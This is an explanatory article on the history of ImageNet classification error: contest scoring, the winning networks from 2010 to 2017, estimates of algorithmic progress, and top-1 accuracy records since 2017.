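# The decline of ImageNet classification error, 2010 to 2026

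## How the contest measured error, and the winning results from 2010 to 2017

ImageNet classification is a standard test in computer vision, the field of getting computers to interpret images. A program has to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that include "red fox", "hook" and "restaurant". From 2010 to 2017 research teams competed in an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), and the winning error fell from 28.2% to about 2.25%. The first two winners relied on visual features that people had designed by hand. Every winner from 2012 on used deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers that learn features from labelled examples.

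### The images and their labels

ImageNet is far larger than the part of it used in the contest. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and collected photographs for each category. By August 2014 they had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the first five contests. For ILSVRC the organisers picked 1,000 categories, none of them a subdivision of another. Researchers call this subset ImageNet-1k.

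Teams received about 1.2 million labelled images to train on and 50,000 labelled validation images to check their progress. The organisers released a test set of 150,000 images in 2010 and 100,000 in later years, but withheld its labels. Each team ran its program on the test images and sent the predictions to an evaluation server, which compared them with the hidden labels and reported the error.

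Each image has exactly one official label, even if it shows several objects, and this affects the scoring. To gather the labels, the organisers searched Flickr and other sites for a category's name in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read a definition of the category and mark the photographs that contained the object. The organisers kept an image if a convincing majority of workers agreed. Nobody listed the other objects in each picture, because doing so for 1,000 categories and more than a million images would have cost far too much.

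### Top-5 error and top-1 accuracy

A single label creates an obvious unfairness. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but carries only the label "strawberry". A program has no way to know which of the two fruits the label names. The organisers therefore let each program name up to five categories per image, and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched. The resulting score is the top-5 error:

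$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

Here N is the number of test images, C<sub>i</sub> is the official label of image i, and c<sub>i1</sub> to c<sub>i5</sub> are the program's five guesses. The function d equals 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. Suppose a program's guesses for the fruit picture are apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and orange. The five values of d are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. If "strawberry" were not on the list, the smallest value would be 1 and the image would count as a mistake.

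Top-1 accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of images for which the program's first guess matches the official label. The fruit picture counts as wrong under this measure because the program put "apple" first. The 2012 winner had a top-5 error of 16.4%, but its first guess was wrong on 38.1% of the validation images, which is a top-1 accuracy of 61.9%.

Allowing five guesses also helps programs that confuse similar classes, even when an image contains only one object. ImageNet-1k has included 120 dog breeds since 2012, and a program that cannot tell five similar terriers apart can name all five. The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

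### The winning entries

The table gives the lowest top-5 error each year among entries that used only the contest's training data. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from the official results on the ImageNet website.

| Year | Winning entry | Team | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | NEC Labs America, University of Illinois, Rutgers | Hand-designed features, linear classifier | 28.2% |
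| 2011 | XRCE | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features, linear classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | Multi-scale modules | 6.7% |
| 2015 | MSRA (ResNet) | Microsoft Research | Shortcut connections | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Third Research Institute, Chinese Ministry of Public Security | Ensemble of networks | 2.99% |
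| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | Momenta, University of Oxford | Channel reweighting | 2.25% |

The winning error rate had its largest fall in percentage points in 2012, when it dropped by 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 the year before. The 2015 winner was the first with an error rate below 5.1%, the organisers' estimate for a trained person.

The test set holds 100,000 images, so each error rate converts directly into a number of misclassified images. In 2012 AlexNet missed 16,422 and the runner-up missed 26,172. By 2015 the margin had shrunk to 14 images, as ResNet missed 3,567 and an entry called ReCeption missed 3,581. A program with this error rate would typically miss about 59 more or fewer on a new set of 100,000 similar images, so the 2015 classification result is effectively a tie. The 2016 result was nearly as close, with the top two teams 40 images apart. The 2017 winner had a clearer lead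 of 230.

In the 2016 and 2017 contests, classification was no longer a separate task. The 2016 rules list the 1,000-category task as object localization, in which a program also has to draw a box around the object (ImageNet, 2016). The organisers reported classification error alongside localization error. In 2017 the SENet team supplied no boxes. It had a localization error of 59% but the lowest classification error of the year (ImageNet, 2017).

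Published accounts often give error rates of 15.3% for AlexNet and 11.2% for Clarifai. Both are genuine test results, but they belong to entries trained partly on outside data, meaning images or annotations that the contest did not supply. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, reports an error of 18.2% on the validation set for a single AlexNet network and 16.4% when the predictions of five such networks were averaged. The 15.3% entry added two networks that were first trained on a full ImageNet release of 15 million images and then adjusted to the contest's categories. The abstract compares 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, but 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with an entry trained on the supplied images. For Clarifai, ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists 12.5% for a single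 network, 11.7% for an average of several, and 11.2% with an extra network trained on 5,000 categories.

In later years, no team that used outside data had the best score. The organisers opened a separate track for these teams in 2014, and the best classification entry in it had an error of 11.4%, well above GoogLeNet's. In 2017 the track's best classification entry had an error of 2.71%.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, were a more lasting source of confusion. Networks make partly different mistakes, so their average is usually more accurate than any one of them. A single 152-layer ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation set, while the ensemble that won the contest scored 3.57% on the test set. The two figures come from different images, but Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that, in their experience, validation and test errors differed by no more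 than 0.1 points, so most of the gap probably comes from the averaging. The single-network figure is the better guide to the quality of a design, because the ensemble figure also reflects how much computing power a team was willing to use.

### From hand-designed features to deep networks

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 first described many small patches of each image with fixed formulas. One formula, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch. Another, local binary patterns, captures texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. The programs then merged the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole image. Finally, a linear classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight and added up the results to get a score for each category.

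NEC's entry combined SIFT with local binary patterns. The Xerox team summarised its patches as Fisher vectors, which record how the patches in one image differ from a statistical model of typical patches. According to the results from ImageNet (2012), an Oxford entry to the next contest represented each image with two Fisher vectors of about 135,000 numbers each, joined end to end, and the team had to compress them to handle the volume of training data. The weakness of the approach was its fixed formulas. Training could adjust the classifier's weights, but if SIFT discarded a detail that separates two breeds of dog, no later stage could recover it.

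**AlexNet.** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton removed the hand-designed stages. Their network took raw pixel values as input and learned everything between the pixels and the label. It was a convolutional network, whose early layers consist of small filters, or grids of weights. The program slides each filter across the image and computes how strongly each patch matches it. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a layer needs few of them and can detect an edge wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and training turned them into detectors of edges, stripes and blobs of colour. Later layers applied filters to the output of earlier ones and so responded to larger patterns. The network had 60 million weights in eight layers: five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit took input from every unit in the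 layer before.

Training such a network means running images through it, comparing the output with the labels, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Toronto team made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once, made this practical. Two GPU cards with 3 GB of memory each finished the training in five to six days. The network did not fit on one card, so the team put half the filters on each, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. The team also replaced each unit's usual S-shaped response curve with max(0, x), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In a trial, a small network with this change needed one-sixth as much training to reach a given error.

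A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones, which is called overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two remedies. They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although many were nearly alike. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the last layers with a probability of one half at every training step. This favours units that are useful in combination with many different others. The network overfitted substantially without dropout, but using it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

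Researchers had been training multilayer networks since the 1980s, so none of this required a new kind of network. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that labelled data and computing power had been missing.

By 2013, a year after AlexNet's win, most entries used convolutional networks. Clarifai won with networks of about AlexNet's size. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, had refined the design with a technique for displaying what the inner layers respond to. The National University of Singapore submitted an entry of the older, hand-designed kind, which had an error of 22.4%. That was better than any hand-designed entry of 2012, but nearly twice Clarifai's error.

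**GoogLeNet.** An object may fill a photograph or occupy a corner of it, so a filter of one fixed size suits some photographs better than others. Google's 2014 network consists largely of modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results for the next layer to use. Without further changes, this would make each layer require more computation than the last, so the designers added small layers that condense the data before the larger filters process it. Russakovsky and colleagues credit these small layers with allowing a much deeper and wider network with little extra computation. GoogLeNet had 22 layers of weights, compared with AlexNet's eight. The runner-up, from Oxford, also relied on depth, with up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%.

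**ResNet.** Adding more layers could also increase error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the Microsoft team found that an ordinary 56-layer network had a higher error rate than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. Overfitting cannot explain that, since an overfitted network does well on its training images. The deeper network also had enough capacity, because it could have copied the shallower network's 20 layers and had the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. The training procedure failed to find that solution.

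The team built the copying into the network. A shortcut connection carries the input x of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output, F(x), so the next group receives F(x) + x. If the extra layers can't improve the result, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is much easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly. The addition also gives the training signal a direct route back to the early layers. With shortcuts, the team could train a 152-layer network and gain accuracy from the depth.

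The winning error fell by less in 2016, to 2.99%, and the leading entries were again ensembles. The 2017 winner, the Squeeze-and-Excitation Network (SENet), added a component that fits into existing designs such as ResNet. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map, called a channel, that shows where in the image its pattern occurs. SENet averages each channel to a single number. A small network uses all these averages to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and SENet multiplies each channel by its weight. The weights depend on the image, so a channel that responds to fur can get a higher weight in a picture of a dog than in one of a ship.

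SENet's entry cut the error by 24.7% relative to 2016, based on the official figures. The organisers' overview slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), give 23.3% because they use scores rounded to 3% and 2.3%.

### Comparing the years, and the end of the contest

The categories and images for classification stayed the same from 2012 to 2017, so the winning error rates of 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017 can be compared directly. Error fell by a factor of about seven. Results from earlier years are less comparable because the categories changed. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, partly to remove ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear location within a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds.

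Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and the amount of training data hardly changed. The AlexNet results support this view. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained and tested a single network on the 2010 data, where its top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. A similar network had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 validation set. The later categories therefore look slightly harder, so the table, if anything, understates the progress made by 2012.

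Keeping one test set for six contests also risked letting teams tune their models to it through repeated submissions. The evaluation server stayed open between contests, and the organizers allowed each team two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48 (ImageNet, 2015). The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day period.

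Repeated submissions bias a score even if nobody sees the hidden labels. If a team submits 200 equally good versions of a program, each with a true error of 5%, their scores will vary by chance, and the team can report the lowest. If the versions made independent mistakes, the lowest score would be almost 0.2 points below the true error. Versions of one program share most of their mistakes, so the real advantage is smaller, but the top two entries in 2015 were only 0.014 points apart. The organisers also pointed out that a team that sees many test scores can use them to decide which ideas to pursue, which makes the test set part of the development process.

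The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised and said that exceeding the limit was a mistake. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu later dismissed the team's lead scientist after finding that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. None of the winning scores in the table comes from this team.

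The contest ended two years later. ImageNet (2017) announced that the workshop on 26 July 2017 would be the last of the competitions, and Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, took over hosting its tasks the same day.

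## How abrupt the 2012 drop was, and how much came from better algorithms

The winning error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, about four times as much as the year before. Whether AlexNet's result was a break from the earlier trend depends on the scale used to measure progress and on how one defines that trend.

### Counting the jump in years of progress

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures the 2012 drop by how many extra years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts is a research group that searches the history of technology for discontinuities, meaning advances well ahead of the earlier trend. In this case, its threshold for a discontinuity was ten years.

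The calculation needs only the winning errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012, which were 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%:

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{f(25.8)-f(16.4)}{f(28.2)-f(25.8)} - 1$$

Here f is the scale used to measure error. On the plain percentage scale, error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and 9.4 points in 2012, so the 2012 drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the 2011 rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, which puts AlexNet 2.9 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts rounds this to 3.

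Percentage points are a questionable unit because mistakes usually become harder to remove as they become rarer. Going from 50% to 49% should be much easier than going from 2% to 1%, yet both count as one point. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every halving of the error equally, AlexNet was 4 years ahead. The average number of images a program labels per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error, rose from 3.5 to 3.9 in 2011 and to 6.1 in 2012. By that measure, AlexNet was 6 years ahead.

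Using each scale means assuming that steady progress would follow a straight line on it. A longer record might show which assumption fits, but the contest had run only twice before AlexNet. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous" and prefers the logarithm and the reciprocal on general grounds. All three results are less than ten years.

### How firm the earlier trend is

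The trend is based on only two data points, so a small change in either one shifts it considerably. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 26.6% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been ten years ahead of the trend on the reciprocal scale.

The other 2012 entries suggest a slower trend. The best of them, from the University of Tokyo, used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. A line from the 2010 winner to this entry falls by only 1 point a year. AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower than the Tokyo entry's, which is about ten years of progress at that rate, or 13 years on a logarithmic scale and 17 on a reciprocal one. But this line ignores the 2011 result, and the 2012 images may have been harder, since the contest added the dog breeds that year. The Xerox team's error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, according to Russakovsky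 and colleagues. A harder test would explain the rise, but the team's entry had also changed.

Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem. On the 2010 test set, AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. Jorge Sánchez and Florent Perronnin, both members of the Xerox team that won in 2011, had reached 25.7%, which Krizhevsky and colleagues give as the best published result before AlexNet. Sánchez and Perronnin's method had almost the same error rate on the 2010 and 2011 images, so the improvement from the 2010 contest to the 2011 one seems real rather than an effect of the changed categories.

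| Scale | Contest winners | Same images (2010 test set) | Trend through the 2012 runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.9 years | 2.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Logarithm | 4.1 years | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| Reciprocal | 5.7 years | 4.8 years | 17 years |

The middle column is the most trustworthy, though it slightly understates AlexNet's lead because the 17.0% comes from a single network, while the 2010 winner averaged six models and the Xerox method averaged two. The best-supported estimate is therefore a jump of roughly three to six years. The larger figures hold only if the 2011 result was a fluke, and the match on the 2010 images is evidence against that.

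### A single jump or a faster pace

If 2012 had been a one-off, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. A convenient measure of pace is the number of times the winning error halved in each year, which is the base-2 logarithm of the previous year's error divided by the current year's. A value of 1 means that the error halved that year.

| Contest | Winning error | Halvings since the previous contest |
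|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.41 |

If the error had kept falling at the 2011 percentage rate after 2012, it would have gone from 16.4% to about 12.6% by 2015, but it fell to 3.57%. In proportional terms, 2012 was the first of four years of fast decline, though not the fastest. Its drop stands out in percentage points partly because the error was higher to begin with.

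More people were also working on the problem. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams in the 2010 to 2012 contests combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. This extra effort, which AlexNet's success helped to attract, probably explains some of the faster pace.

The best evidence for a break is how quickly researchers changed their methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and nearly all entries used them by 2014. It quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of the approach, as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), deep networks were neglected because many researchers thought them impractical to compute and theoretically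 inelegant.

Error fell as fast as the methods changed. In 2013 nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error on the same test images. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and the University of Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" for large-scale object recognition, though they also describe the winning results as a "steady reduction of error every year".

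The change was more gradual outside the ImageNet contest. Cireşan and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained deep networks on GPUs two years before AlexNet. They mention earlier GPU networks, including convolutional ones from 2009 that ran about a hundred times faster than on ordinary processors. In 2011 the same group trained convolutional networks on GPUs, and an ensemble of them won a traffic-sign recognition contest.

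*My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, reports that the winning ensemble made half as many errors as people did, a third as many as the nearest rival network and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks. Schmidhuber had an interest in presenting his group's result favourably, but he also conceded, in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), that traffic signs are a highly restricted subject and that children are much better at recognising things in general. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the group's work and note that AlexNet's division across two GPUs resembles one of the group's designs.

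Speech recognition had also turned to deep learning before AlexNet's win. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) dates that shift to between 2009 and early 2012, and cites a 2009 workshop on the subject organised by Deng, Yu and Hinton.

These two accounts are compatible because the table of winners shows only the best entry, and no deep network had entered before 2012. Networks could improve for years without affecting the winning error, until somebody submitted one that already outperformed the older methods. The sudden drop therefore reflects how the contest recorded progress and which methods computer-vision researchers chose to use, and is much weaker evidence that neural networks suddenly improved.

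### Compute needed for a fixed accuracy

The networks that won after 2012 had better designs, but their makers also had faster hardware and larger budgets. To separate these causes, researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computation, or "compute", it takes to train a network to a fixed accuracy. They count compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If a new design reaches the same accuracy with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, whatever computer it runs on.

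Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained public versions of AlexNet and many later networks at the AI company OpenAI. They calculated how many operations each network needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy that AlexNet reached in their own training run. To do this, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in each pass through the training set and the number of passes needed.

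AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, matched its accuracy in four, and each pass needed about half as many operations. Together, these changes cut the computation required 44-fold over seven years, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Multiplying the two gains suggests that the cost of matching AlexNet fell nearly 500-fold.

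Some of the savings came from needing fewer training passes rather than from lighter networks. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed about 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but reached the target in one-eleventh of the passes, so it used 4.3 times less computation overall. By 2018, ShuffleNet, a compact network, needed 25 times less computation than AlexNet.

The exact figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped training there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, more smoothly when training the later networks, but kept AlexNet's original schedule. The smoother schedule often raised the later networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

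As a check, they repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the 2015 winner. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold in about four years. They report that efficiency doubled every 17 months, although the rounded figures imply closer to every 14. Either way, the pace was similar to that at AlexNet's level.

The most serious omission is whatever AlexNet itself gained over hand-designed features, because the count begins with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach 16.4% error, or whether they could have reached it. Hernandez and Brown think their figure may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress for this reason.

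Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much some parts of AlexNet contributed to its 2012 result. Averaging five networks cut the error by 1.8 percentage points. Using a second GPU to double the number of filters in most layers cut it by 1.2 points, as did rescaling each filter's response by those of its neighbours. Each gain is small compared with AlexNet's lead of almost ten points, so most of the lead probably came from the basic approach of learning the features in a large network. That required both the algorithm and the computing power to run it, and no one has measured how much each contributed.

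### Dividing the credit after AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did attempt such a division for the years that followed. They trained no networks. They collected the published accuracy, training compute and number of training images of more than a hundred models, and fitted a formula to them:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.154\,\log(\text{compute})$$

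$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.063\,\log(\text{data})$$

P is the predicted top-1 accuracy, C is effective compute, D is effective data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. C and D are in multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The formula predicts 61% accuracy for AlexNet, close to the 61.9% that its five-network ensemble achieved.

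The year terms represent better algorithms, or strictly everything that improved over time apart from compute and data. Each year adds 0.159, so log(compute) can fall by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, while C stays the same. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is a halving every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. The year term for data was too small to distinguish from zero, so algorithms mainly helped by making better use of compute.

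"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide an improvement among its causes. This is difficult because the causes interact. For example, a better algorithm alone might add 10 points of accuracy, more compute alone 6, and both together 20. The algorithm then gets credit for 10 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so the algorithm gets 12 points and compute gets 8.

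| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Better algorithms accounted for about two-thirds of the progress in the first years after AlexNet. Their share was smaller in comparisons that end with BiT-L and ViT-e, which are much larger models pretrained on huge image collections. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's own summary of the study, gives rough overall shares of 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data.

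The formula assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate, because there was too little data to estimate a rate for each year. It therefore cannot show whether algorithms also improved unusually fast from 2012 to 2015, when contest error fell quickly.

### Why the two estimates differ

A halving every nine months would give a saving of about 650 times over seven years, compared with the 44 times that Hernandez and Brown measured. But the nine-month estimate is very uncertain. Its range runs from a halving every 25 months, which would give a saving of 10 times, to one every 4 months, which would give about 2 million. The two studies are compatible because the measured 44 is well inside that range, largely because the range is so wide.

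Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. One is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target. Old designs can reach a low accuracy with only a little more compute than new ones, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a very high accuracy, so a harder target makes new algorithms look better. In their analysis, the halving time drops from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to less than one month at 88%. But even at 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level, the halving time is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole gap.

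Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that faster GPU software libraries count as progress in their study but not in the earlier one. This can be only part of the answer, because a faster library does not change the number of operations and so matters only for models whose compute they inferred from training time. The two studies also used different models. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by automated search, including EfficientNet, which produced the figure of 44.

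Some recent criticism of estimates for language models also applies here. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A formula in which algorithm quality depends only on the year therefore misattributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, or the reverse. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the better algorithms were used with larger or smaller training sets. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has this weakness, and the direction of the error is unknown. Hernandez and Brown largely avoid this problem because they ran most of the training themselves.

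The other criticism is that there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest efficiency gains in language models grow with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an example from those experiments. A modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If image networks behave similarly, a measurement at AlexNet's modest level of performance misses much of the gain, while a formula fitted to ever larger models counts some of the benefit of scale as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same objection to any method that credits algorithms with all the progress that compute can't explain.

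The ImageNet estimate is still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to model whether AI could accelerate its own development, and finds that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

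## Top-1 accuracy since 2017, and how well it carries over to new images

After the contest ended in 2017, top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images became the usual measure of progress on ImageNet-1k. The record rose from 88.4% in 2019 to 91.1% in 2023, and no well-supported result has clearly passed it since. Models are less accurate on newly collected photographs of the same categories, by an amount that depends on the photographs and on the models' other training data.

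### From top-5 error to top-1 accuracy

By the end of the contest, top-5 error had become too small to separate good models. OpenCodePapers, an archive of benchmark results, lists both top-1 and top-5 error for some of them. Between Google's BiT-L (2019) and Microsoft's Florence (2021), top-5 error fell by about half a point, from 1.54% to 0.98%, while top-1 error fell by 2.5 points, from 12.46% to 9.95%.

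The validation set was also more convenient than the hidden test set because its labels are public, so a team can score a model as often as it likes. Reporting validation accuracy was common practice by the time *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* appeared in 2019.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give three conditions under which a test score reflects accuracy on new images from the same source. The test images must be independent of the model, drawn independently and at random from one population, and sufficiently numerous. Public validation labels threaten the first condition because any team can now keep the best of hundreds of attempts, which Baidu's team could do only by breaking the contest's rules. Models trained on billions of web photographs may also have seen some of the validation images during training.

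Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, illustrate how much the choice between reporting a model's last score and its best can matter. One of their models began to overfit during its final training, so they reported both its last score and its "oracle" score, the best from the run. On the validation set, both were 90.71%. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set, the oracle score was 0.29 points higher, a small difference but larger than the margins by which recent records have beaten their predecessors.

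ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images is large enough to tell 88% accuracy from 90%, but hardly large enough to tell 91.0% from 91.1%. For a model with 91% accuracy, chance typically moves the score by about 0.13 points, or 64 images.

### The records from 2019 to 2023

| Model | First posted | Weights | Extra training images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | November 2019 | 480 million | 300 million unlabelled | 88.4% |
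| ViT-H/14 | October 2020 | 633 million | 300 million labelled | 88.55% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | March 2020 | 480 million | 300 million unlabelled | 90.2% |
| Model soups (BASIC-L) | March 2022 | 2.4 billion | 5 billion labelled, 6.6 billion captioned | 90.98% |
| CoCa | May 2022 | 2.1 billion | 3 billion labelled, 1.8 billion captioned | 91.0% |
| BASIC-L with Lion | February 2023 | 2.4 billion | 5 billion labelled, 6.6 billion captioned | 91.1% |

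Each date is when the paper first appeared online, but some papers reported higher scores in revisions. Meta Pseudo Labels comes after ViT-H/14 in the table because its 90.2% appeared in a later revision.

Most of these scores come from the leaderboard of Papers with Code, a website where researchers posted benchmark results. According to Coursera, Meta ran the site until it shut down on 24 July 2025, and the surviving copies of its data no longer change. The leaderboard therefore lacks newer results.

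All six models used images from outside ImageNet-1k, which has only about 1,200 training images per category, very few for a network with hundreds of millions of weights. The most common remedy is pretraining followed by fine-tuning. One example is ViT-H/14, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small square patches and uses all of them to compute its description of each one. Google first trained it to predict rough, automatically generated labels for 300 million images in JFT, a private collection. Google then replaced its last layer with a new one for the 1,000 ImageNet categories and continued training on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining has already produced most of the shape and texture features the network needs, so the smaller set is only needed to fit the network to the categories.

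More pretraining data usually raises accuracy. Chen and colleagues report 85.07% for ViT-L/16, a smaller vision transformer, after pretraining on a version of ImageNet about ten times the size of ImageNet-1k. The same design reached 87.72% after pretraining on JFT's 300 million images, though some of that gain comes from the larger input images used in the second test.

BASIC-L and CoCa also learned from captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar and the lists for other pairs less similar. Captions describe far more things than a fixed set of labels, and the web has billions of them. A model trained this way can classify images without any ImageNet training by choosing the category name whose list is closest to the image's, a method called zero-shot classification.

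Noisy Student used images without labels or captions. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet-1k labelled 300 million other images, and a larger "student" network then trained on both collections. The student became the next teacher, and the process repeated. Copying a teacher would normally reproduce its mistakes, but this student had to match the teacher's labels for clean images while seeing distorted versions, with parts of its own network randomly switched off. This pushed it towards features that remained useful despite these changes.

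In Noisy Student, the teacher stays fixed while the student trains, so the student can't correct a bad label. Meta Pseudo Labels also trains the teacher. After each student update, it tests the student on properly labelled images and adjusts the teacher to produce more useful labels. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.2% with a network of the same size.

Model soups improved the last step, fine-tuning. Researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings and keep the best version. A model soup instead averages the weights of several versions. All the versions start from the same pretrained weights and usually end up close together, so their average tends to be a good network too, with some of the quirks of individual runs cancelled out. A soup is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than one version, whereas an ensemble has to run every network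 on every image. A soup of ViT-G/14 models, which are larger relatives of ViT-H/14, scored 90.94%, compared with 90.45% for an earlier single version, although some of the difference may come from better fine-tuning settings.

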